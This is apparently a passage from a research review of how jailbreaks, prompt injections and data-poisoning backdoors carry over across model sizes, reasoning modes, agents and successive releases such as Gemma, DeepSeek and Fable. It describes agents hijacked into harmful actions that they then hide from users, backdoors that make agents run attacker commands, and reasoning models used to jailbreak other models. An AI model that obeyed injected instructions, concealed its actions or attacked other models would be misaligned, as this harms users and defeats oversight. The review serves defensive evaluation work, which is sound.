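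Most of the experiments turned the models into classifiers, for example to detect spam. Each attack added a short string of tokens to a text that the model had classified correctly, and it succeeded if the model then misclassified the text. This test avoids the problem of unreliable judges. One attack chose the tokens at random, another was GCG, and a third, BEAST, built up the string token by token without using gradients.

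Before training against attacks, larger models were only sometimes more robust. GCG's success rate against Pythia models that classified film reviews fell from almost 100% on the smallest model to less than 20% on the largest. On spam, however, GCG did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. In a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. Robustness improved most clearly with size in Qwen2.5's chat models on harmful requests, and those models had already had safety training.

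Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model and trains it on the results. In each round, they added 200 new attacked texts to a pool, then trained the model on a mix of pooled and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they needed more in total.

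A developer can train only against attacks that it knows about, so the researchers also tested the models against different ones.

| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Stronger version of GCG | Robustness held at all sizes |
| GCG | BEAST, a weaker attack | Robustness carried over at all sizes |
| Random tokens | GCG, a stronger attack | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models; large models gained little |
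| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness; small models improved more slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | No size was reliably protected |

Larger models did better when the attack string moved a short distance, but not when it moved to the other end of the text. The researchers ran this last test only once per model because it was expensive, but models of every size failed it. A successor trained on old attacks may therefore resist those attacks and stronger versions of them. It may still be vulnerable to an attack that differs in a seemingly minor way, and replaying the old attacks would not reveal this.

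The same experiments allowed the researchers to compare the costs of attack and defence. For each model size, they measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. If D is the defender's computation and A is the attacker's, the results roughly follow:

A = c × D^s

Here c depends on the model, and s was below 1 at every size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled the adversarial training would force the attacker to use only 1.41 times as much effort. An attacker who also doubled their effort would gain an advantage. The defender did even worse when the test attack differed from the training attack.

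Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, since attackers needed more compute to overcome a given amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this trend continued, defence could eventually take less compute than attack, but they are extrapolating a long way from old classifiers with one kind of defence. Later testing shows that some products have become much harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute needed about 40 times as much expert effort to break one leading system as it had needed for another released six months earlier. It attributes such progress to added layers of safeguards and developers' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks. Model size may also have contributed, but we can't tell from this comparison.

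### How many poisoned documents a larger model needs

One measurement of a different kind of attack, data poisoning, has held up well across model sizes. The attacker plants material in a model's training data, usually to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, so poisoning larger models, which train on more data, would have required more documents.

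For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard training set contained about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 documents, but not with 100.

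Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of documents was the right quantity to carry over from the smallest model to the largest, because carrying over the percentage would have overestimated the number needed by a factor of about 22.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. But the behaviours tested were simple, and the pretraining experiments did not include the safety training that a real model would go through afterwards. A backdoor that switched the model's language also gradually weakened when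 the researchers continued pretraining on clean data.

Later fine-tuning studies generally find that larger models are no safer. *PoisonForge* (2026) found no consistent relationship between model size and attack success among 12 models of 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. It reports an average success rate of 38.8% with ten poisoned examples, which made up 1% of the training set. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, though this comparison is based on a few training runs.

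Clean data sometimes matters, however. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a hidden behaviour that models learned only when the training data contained clean examples as well as poisoned ones. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% as the clean data grew to 400,000 examples. With 500, adding clean examples lowered the success rate once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example. A fixed number of poisoned examples could thus work over a wide range of dataset sizes, but only if that number was large enough.

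Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put each model through three further stages of clean training to turn it into an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. Models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters all trained on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries for 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of requests, respectively. The larger models were therefore more vulnerable to the same amount of poison. Results varied widely between training runs, from 24% to 84% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

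With 250 documents, the attack failed completely at all three model sizes. This suggests that 250 is not a general threshold, although Hu and colleagues trained only one model per condition. It is unclear whether a larger number would work across sizes. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, success rates were 0.6% on the smallest model, 20.8% on the middle one and 0.8% on the largest. Each model in this comparison had a training set matched to its size, as in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, but with one run per size, chance could account for much of the difference.

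## From chat models to reasoning models and agents

Developers can make a model more capable without making it larger by training it to reason before it answers. A reasoning model works through the problem in a chain of intermediate text, then writes its reply with that text in its context. Longer chains take more inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Developers also turn language models into agents, which use tools and read material from outside the conversation. Either change can alter how well an old attack works.

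Reasoning could make the bookshop's chatbot safer, because the chatbot could work out before answering that the school play is a pretext and check the request against its rules. But reasoning also gives an attacker more steps to influence, and the chatbot might reason its way to making an exception. If it does comply, better reasoning is likely to make its help more useful to the attacker.

Recognising a harmful request doesn't guarantee a refusal. Reddy described asking the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, without a jailbreak, how to make money with ransomware. The model's reasoning identified this as a serious crime but ended with a plan to give the steps and include a warning. Reasoning also doesn't always help models recognise attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports that every model it tested as an attack detector did better with reasoning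 switched off, although the reasoning budgets were small.

### The same family with and without reasoning

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compares a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one in each of three model families, using 35 tests of seven kinds. The table gives attack success rates for six kinds, in percent, with the non-reasoning model first. In the cross-site scripting tests, the attack is meant to make the model output code that would run in a reader's web browser.

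| Attack | DeepSeek | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 3.7 → 81.5 | 48.1 → 25.9 | 40.7 → 81.5 |
| Suffix | 0.0 → 47.4 | 23.1 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 42.3 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 26.0 → 26.2 | 59.6 → 65.9 | 26.1 → 31.3 |
| Prompt injection | 52.0 → 52.6 | 82.0 → 68.0 | 68.1 → 54.1 |
| Requests for malware | 89.5 → 64.2 | 75.1 → 70.6 | 88.6 → 61.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 37.2 → 0.0 | 50.0 → 1.1 | 13.3 → 10.0 |

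Averaged over the tests, attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time on the non-reasoning models and 42.5% on the reasoning models. The reasoning models' small advantage depends on the mix of attacks. Role-play jailbreaks made up 17 of the 35 tests, while TAP and suffix attacks accounted for one each. If all seven kinds of attack counted equally, the averages would be 44.4% and 45.1%, and the reasoning models would look slightly worse.

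Reasoning models in all three families were less likely to write malware than their non-reasoning counterparts, but TAP succeeded far more often against them in two families and less often in the third. Every TAP rate in the table is a multiple of 1/27, so each may come from only 27 responses. The paired models also differ in more than reasoning. The Llama pair consists of a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta and a 49-billion-parameter one from Nvidia, and the non-reasoning Qwen model specialises in coding.

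Some models have a switch for reasoning, so researchers can compare the two modes without changing the weights. Even then, reasoning does not consistently help or hinder attacks. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) describes two kinds of prompt injection against Qwen-Flash in four simulated settings. Switching reasoning on raised the success rate in seven of the eight comparisons, in one case from 33.3% to 66.0%. The paper suggests that reasoning made the model better at carrying out complex injected goals but no better at detecting them. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning made injections less successful against Qwen3 but more successful against Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

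The switch that turns reasoning off is also imperfect. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per competition maths problem with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on. Comparisons between the two modes may therefore understate the effect of reasoning.

Jia and colleagues also measured when an agent's response to an injection becomes settled. They replayed a task up to the point where the agent had just read the injection, then let it continue several times from that identical point. Let p(s) be the probability that the agent obeys when it continues from point s, and ȳ the overall share of runs in which it obeys. The share of the variation in outcomes that was already fixed when the agent read the injection is:

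V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ × (1 − ȳ))

Suppose an agent obeys the injection in half of all runs. If it always obeys from half of the points and never from the others, V is 1. If it obeys half the time from every point, V is 0. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it, so with reasoning, more of the outcome depended on what the model happened to write after reading the injection.

Reasoning makes a single replay of an old attack less reliable as a test. Two runs of the same task had the same outcome 90% to 99% of the time without reasoning, but only 65% to 94% of the time with it. On three of the four sets of tasks, testers would need 3 to 11 runs per task to have a 90% chance that the majority result is right. An old injection that fails once on a newer model with reasoning might well succeed on the next try.

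### More inference compute

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how much two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned about each answer. The models were not trained against the attacks. In one task, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked section of text, which the attacker could fill with anything. Attackers succeeded more often when they put in more effort, but for any fixed amount of effort, their success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Injections hidden in web pages followed a similar pattern.

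Extra reasoning did not protect models against requests for harmful information. A language model acting as the attacker could get answers within a few attempts at every level of compute. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about what the target was allowed to answer. The attacker would remove the harmful intent from a request and ask for general information on the same subject. Answering might be within the target's rules, but the judge compared the answer with the original request and counted it as a success. Extra reasoning can help a model apply a rule only if the developer has made the rule clear.

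In a small transfer experiment from the same study, forty human red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of compute without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Level of compute | Replayed prompts that succeeded | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
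| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Most prompts failed when only the amount of reasoning changed, though some might also have failed if repeated at their original level. The top three levels were about equally resistant to replayed prompts. The gap between the lowest and highest levels is harder to interpret, because the prompts replayed at level 1 all came from higher levels, while those replayed at level 5 all came from lower ones. If prompts that succeed against a more resistant target transfer better, part of the gap comes from the prompts' origin.

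Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar patterns in 12 open reasoning models. When they raised the limit on QwQ-32B's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions the model ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%, but refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

The result reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the chain of reasoning instead of the final answer. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of injections that left no trace in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. Small risks add up over a long chain, as they do over repeated attempts at a jailbreak. If every token has at least a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance that a chain contains a harmful token is at least about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

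Harmful text in a model's chain of thought doesn't necessarily cause harm if the final answer is safe and nobody sees the reasoning. But some models call tools while they reason, and those calls can have consequences before the final answer appears.

Longer reasoning also helps less against stronger attacks. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point to a test by Zaremba and colleagues that used adversarial images made for Google's Bard. The images fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of compute. McDonald and colleagues propose that a model can reason about a safety rule only if it can still follow instructions when the input is under attack, and that this requires its training to have included something like the attack.

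They tested this by adding an explicit rule to ignore text inside an image to the prompts of three vision-language models with different amounts of adversarial training. In the most robust model, the rule raised the attacker's loss, which is higher when the attack is further from succeeding, from 12.4 to 21.1. The rule made almost no difference in the middle model, and the attack still succeeded against the least robust one. In a separate reasoning model, extra compute added little robustness until the researchers adversarially trained its vision component. A successor that reasons for longer may therefore gain little robustness against attacks unlike anything in its training.

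Reasoning also gives attackers new targets. One class of attack tries to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found that o1-preview resisted their version much better than o1-mini did, and they note that developers can watch for unusually short reasoning. Another class feeds a model text that resembles its own reasoning. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports success rates of up to 50% for this approach, with effects that vary by target model.

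### Reasoning models as attackers

A model's reasoning ability can also help someone attack other models. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Nature Communications, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver instructed four reasoning models to jailbreak nine target models. The attackers then held a ten-turn conversation with each target about each of 70 harmful requests, without human help.

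The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that at least one reply received the highest harm score for 68 of the 70 requests. Each request had about 360 chances to succeed, across 36 pairs of attacker and target and ten turns per conversation. The separate figures for attackers and targets are more useful for judging a particular model. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 drew a reply with the highest harm score from at least one target on 90% of requests, compared with 12.86% for Qwen3 235B. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave such a reply on 90% of requests, compared with 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

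To check whether reasoning mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, and had it attack the targets on a random subset of requests. Only four of 900 replies received the highest score, and the average harm score was 0.885 out of 5, compared with 1.845 for DeepSeek-R1. But reasoning ability alone evidently doesn't make a model a good attacker, since Qwen3 235B, which does reason, averaged only 0.55. It often revealed its strategy to the target or started trying to prevent the jailbreak.

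The method is easy to apply to a new target because it consists of written instructions and a choice of attacker. Reddy also reported that jailbreaks written by DeepSeek-R1 worked across different models. But a small change to the target can matter as much as the choice of attacker. When Hagendorff and colleagues repeated part of the test with a fixed safety reminder after every message to the targets, only five of DeepSeek-R1's 900 prompts produced the highest score.

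### Whose instructions an agent follows

Suppose the bookshop lets its chatbot read email and order stock. A supplier sends a price list with a hidden instruction to order 400 copies of an atlas. Ordering books is part of the chatbot's job, so the order doesn't resemble the harmful requests it learned to refuse. The order is wrong because the instruction came from the supplier instead of the shop.

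Testers of chat models mostly examine what the model says, but testers of agents also have to examine what the model does and on whose instructions. Some measurements are easier with agents because a program can check, for example, whether the agent placed an order, while a judge has to decide whether text is harmful.

The public competition in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* tested both kinds of failure in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules, using agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks typed directly by the user succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks through material that the agent read. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. The two types of attack were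 not always tried on the same jobs, so differences between the jobs may explain some of the gap.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks, taking up to five for each combination of model and job, and replayed them on 19 models. One attack per job broke the rules in 20% to 60% of jobs, depending on the model. With ten attacks, the figure was close to 100% for most models. Attacks that worked on more robust models also tended to work on less robust ones.

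Some attacks needed little adaptation. With only the harmful task changed, one template worked for 58% of tasks on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, which comes from a different developer. The organisers chose this template for its breadth, and they describe most of the attacks as highly tailored to one model and behaviour.

### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition limited to indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. The agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and then conceal it in its final reply.

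Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't show that agents had become safer since the 27.1% of 2025, because the newer competition counted individual attempts instead of sessions, required concealment, and used different models and scenarios. Participants could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type.

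For the transfer experiment, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They replayed these once on the 13 original models and two others. They used a slightly smaller set for the four models that could not process images, including both versions of Kimi K2. The table shows some of the results.

| Target model | Attacks in the set found on this model | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
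|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 315 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | 0 | 35% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 211 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 2.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest model to break in the competition, but two others did worse when the researchers replayed the same attacks on all the models. So a ranking based on fresh attacks can differ from one based on replayed attacks.

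Each model's replay score includes attacks first found on that model, which makes its successor look better by comparison. The replayed attacks included 344 first found on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none first found on Gemini 3 Pro. Even if all 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 37% of the remaining attacks must have succeeded, more than twice the 16% for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model was therefore clearly more resistant to these old attacks, but nobody in this experiment tailored attacks to it.

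The comparison between the two versions of Kimi K2 has the same bias in the other direction, because the set included 211 attacks that had already beaten the reasoning version. The reasoning version still did better. The competition provides little other evidence on reasoning, because ten of the 13 original models ran with reasoning off. In the 2025 competition, reasoning had little consistent benefit. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini.

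How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it was found on. The 44 attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks found on Qwen3 VL succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks capable of overcoming strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

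Selection could produce part of this pattern. Participants could develop an attack on an easier model before moving to a harder one, so some of the 44 attacks may have already worked on another model. Skilled participants may also have been more likely to break Opus 4.5, and their attacks might be better in general. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know the order in which each participant tried the models.

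Dziemian and colleagues caution that attacks from less robust models dominate the replay set. The Claude and GPT models together supplied only 609 of its 2,679 attacks. The 2.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 is about 67 successful attacks. At least 22 of these were first found on Opus 4.5 itself. Such attacks make up less than 2% of the set, but they worked again at least half the time. A low overall success rate against a strong successor may therefore mean mostly that attacks found on weak models don't work on it. Attacks found on its most robust predecessor or competitor would be a harder test.

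Some attacks again worked widely with minimal changes. The largest universal cluster contained 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation. They covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios, but 63 successful attacks can account for at most a third of the 189 possible combinations of those models and scenarios. Still, a defender who blocked only the exact wording of one attack would not block the others.

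### What carried over from chat

Several patterns from chat models reappear in agents. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from a model that was harder to attack worked on an easier one far more often than the reverse, and attacks written by people showed the same asymmetry in both competitions. Related models also share weaknesses. In 2025, attacks transferred especially well between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Larger models are still not reliably safer. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) reports no correlation between size and security among 34 models tested for use in agents.

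Refusals carried over less well. In tests Reddy described, models with a web browser carried out harmful requests that they would refuse in conversation. GPT-4o completed about 35% of the safe tasks, and its success rate on harmful ones was not much lower. The low score on safe tasks shows that part of its apparent safety came from a lack of skill. A successor that is better at using a browser could therefore do more harm even if it refuses just as often.

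Concealment has no close counterpart in ordinary jailbreaks, where the attacker wants to see the harmful answer. In the 2026 competition, most success rates combine two probabilities:

ASR = P(agent takes the harmful action) × P(agent conceals it, given that it took the action)

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, these were about 16% and 53%, which multiply to give a success rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 concealed only 23.7% of its harmful actions, so its success rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. A developer could halve the reported success rate without preventing any harmful actions, by training an agent to conceal half as many of them. Disclosure would help the user respond, but it might come too late if the agent had already sent a confidential file.

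An agent's vulnerability also depends on the software around the model and the type of work it does. When Jia and colleagues moved the list of available tools from the start of Qwen3-8B's input to just after the newest material, the agent followed injected instructions in 29% of the same banking tasks, down from 48%. Dziemian and colleagues ranked attack strategies separately for tool use, coding and computer use, and only one strategy reached the top three in more than one setting. If a developer moves a model from answering email to writing code, testers will need to look for effective attacks again.

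## What happened between successive models

Testers need to know how much of the old evidence still holds, and they can find out by comparing a new model with its predecessor. But developers usually change several things at once between releases, so the comparison can't show which change stopped an old attack from working.

Researchers have compared successive models since at least 2023. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such comparisons. Chen and colleagues gave seven kinds of task to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that some results had improved and others had declined. Liu and colleagues found that updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen did not consistently make the models more robust to attack. Santos de Moura and colleagues also studied the security of code written by 32 models from seven families.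 In every family, the newest models wrote more code that both worked and passed security tests than the oldest did, but some of the newest models reintroduced types of vulnerability that their predecessors had avoided. That study did not involve attacks on the models, but a better average can also hide a new weakness to jailbreaks.

### Four generations of Gemma

Google has released four generations of its open Gemma models since 2024. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) attacked one model from each generation with the same automated search. The models have 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters, and the last two also accept images.

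The search sorts attacks into a grid by strategy (such as role-play), text encoding and category of harm. Each cell keeps only the attack that a judge model scores highest. For the bookshop's chatbot, one cell might hold the best role-play request in plain English, and the next cell the best one in pig Latin. The search then mutates and recombines these attacks to produce new ones. After 200 rounds of 50 attacks, the grid holds an archive of up to 288 attacks.

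Mitra's attack success rate is the share of attacks in the archive that draw a harmful answer. Each attack in the archive is the best of many, so the rate measures how many kinds of attack can succeed, not how often a typical attempt does. The table gives percentages averaged over three searches per model, except for the last row, which comes from sending 400 undisguised HarmBench requests to each model once.

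| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Cybercrime | 70.4 | 47.2 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| Misinformation | 7.4 | 16.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 |
| Undisguised requests | 5.2 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 4.6 |

Gemma 3 was easier to break than both its predecessor and its successor. All three searches on Gemma 3 gave higher rates (32.9% to 35.2%) than any search on Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%) or Gemma 4 (7.5% to 14.8%). But three searches per model are too few to establish statistical significance when comparing two models. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of these every result in one group is higher than every result in the other, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

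The three searches also used the same trained model, so their spread doesn't include the variation that retraining would produce. Chang and colleagues estimated the standard error from retraining at 3.44 percentage points in much smaller models. The rise of 14.7 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is much larger than that, and undisguised requests also succeeded about twice as often on Gemma 3. The regression is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

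A tester who used Gemma 3's results to decide where to look in Gemma 4 would have been right about misinformation and wrong about cybercrime. A single search of Gemma 4 could also have misled them, because in the copyright category one search succeeded in 69.4% of cells while the other two succeeded in 2.8%.

### Replaying the Gemma attacks

Mitra then replayed each archive on the other three generations. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks produced a harmful answer. For Gemma 3 attacks replayed on Gemma 4, it was 2.4%, counting attacks that had failed on Gemma 3. Even if every attack that worked on Gemma 4 had also worked on Gemma 3, only about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 would have transferred (2.4 / 33.7).

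The replayed attacks did no better than undisguised requests. They succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, compared with 11.3% for undisguised requests, and 1.4% to 2.8% of the time on Gemma 4, compared with 4.6%. The comparison is rough because the archives and the undisguised set contain different mixes of requests, but there is no sign in it that the old disguises still helped.

A fresh search for attacks broke Gemma 3 more often than any other generation. Yet Gemma 3 failed on at most 6.7% of the attacks replayed from any other generation, while Gemma 2 had failed on 19.0% of the attacks evolved against it. A tester with only these last two figures would have wrongly concluded that Gemma 3 was much safer.

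The paper's results changed greatly when its definition of success changed. Version 1 counted every response that wasn't a refusal. If the bookshop's chatbot received a disguised request for an ending and described the cover instead, version 1 would have counted that as a success. Version 2, from November 2026, also requires the judge to label the response harmful. By this standard, version 1 had overstated success by 2 to 3 times when the search ran directly on a model, and by 6 to 16 times when attacks found on one generation were replayed on another. The error was larger for replayed attacks because they often still avoided a refusal without getting harmful content. Mitra also withdrew version 1's claims of statistical significance, which came from a calculation error.

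The new standard depends on a small judge with 8 billion parameters. In an audit, a larger judge confirmed 34 of the 46 responses (74%) that the small judge had labelled harmful, including 18 of 21 in cybercrime but only 5 of 10 in copyright. The fall measured for cybercrime between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 is therefore more reliable than any result about copyright.

Mitra suspects that adding image support to Gemma 3 disturbed its safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the hardest to break, so image support alone can't cause the problem. Changes to the training data or the preference training could equally be the cause. Or Gemma 3 may just have been better than its predecessors at giving useful answers to complicated requests.

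### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

A similar reversal occurred between a recent Anthropic model and its point release. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attacks on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 through an ordinary API. Opus and Fable are separate lines, so only Fable 5.1 is a direct successor to another model in the study.

An attacker model used TAP and PAP against each target on the same 7,826 harmful requests. A scoring model flagged apparent successes, and five judge models from different companies then reviewed them. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of the five agreed. The table gives the results in percent. The last two rows leave out attempts that got an empty response.

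| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| PAP | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Both methods together | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Attempts that drew a response | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| TAP, responses only | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| PAP, responses only | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models and the easiest to break. Most of the increase in successful attacks from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from persuasion. PAP, a persuasion attack that makes one attempt and gets no feedback, succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1, while TAP's successes increased much less.

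Fable 5 also gave an empty response to almost half the attempts, and an empty response can't be harmful. Among attempts that got a response, TAP worked about as well on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from declining to engage. This comparison is imperfect because the two models responded to different sets of prompts, and Fable 5 may have blocked the most dangerous ones. The rate across all attempts is also the relevant one for assessing the product as it stands. But the rate among answered attempts indicates what might happen if a successor blocked fewer requests, as Fable 5.1 did.

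The three models had largely different weak points. Opus 4.8 did worst on technical requests, with success rates of 26.7% for phishing and ransomware and 21.9% for exploit development. No attack in the exploit category succeeded against either Fable model. Fable 5.1's worst result was 45.6%, for psychological manipulation, followed by 31.7% for white-collar crime. Fable 5 was the most robust overall but the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Its successor did improve in one serious area, child safety, where TAP's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

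### How much the change of attacker matters

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacker. The original attacker was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and the replacement was a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8. Both had their refusals removed. A better attacker could raise the success rate without any change in the target.

Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped about equally with both methods, whereas PAP's success rate rose 18-fold and TAP's less than twofold. But a more persuasive attacker could produce the same pattern, because PAP gets only one attempt and depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, while TAP can recover from a poor first prompt. The improvement on child-safety requests is better evidence that the target changed, since a stronger attacker wouldn't make a model look safer. Running the new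 attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

The scoring model that guided TAP also changed. In the first round, a separate model scored the responses during the search, while in the Fable 5.1 round the attacker scored them itself. The final judges upheld 93.8% of the successes flagged in the Fable 5.1 round, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5. The new scorer may have been stricter. If so, it probably missed some real successes, which the judges could not recover because they saw only flagged responses. TAP's figure for Fable 5.1 could therefore be too low, which would mean the model is more vulnerable than it appears.

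The ranking also depends on how many of the five judges' votes are required. Fable 5 was the most robust model at every threshold. Fable 5.1 came last when three or more votes were required, but Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two were enough. Leaving aside the uncertainty about the attacker, the evidence that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is less robust than Opus 4.8.

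Anthropic's own test results are partly consistent with this. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so this hints that the training changed as well as the filters. Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A developer can find no catastrophic universal jailbreak while a tester finds hundreds of less serious failures, because their tests measure different things.

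One model name can cover more than one set of safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 after launch. In over 99% of cases, it blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. An attack success rate for "Fable 5" should therefore include the test date. Franco's figures describe the safeguards in place during testing. Anthropic has since released another successor, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

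### A public jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek

An attack template written for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the next, although the Gemma results might suggest that exact inputs rarely survive a new generation. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on harmful requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every undisguised request. The researchers then wrapped the requests in a fixed template that somebody had published on social media for the previous model, V3.2, and it succeeded on every request.

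This is unusually clear evidence that an input still works, because the template was responsible for the whole increase from 0% with undisguised requests to 100%. On Gemma, replayed attacks did no better than plain requests. The new model was also more than a lightly retrained copy. Santos de Moura and colleagues list V3.2 at 671 billion parameters and V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion.

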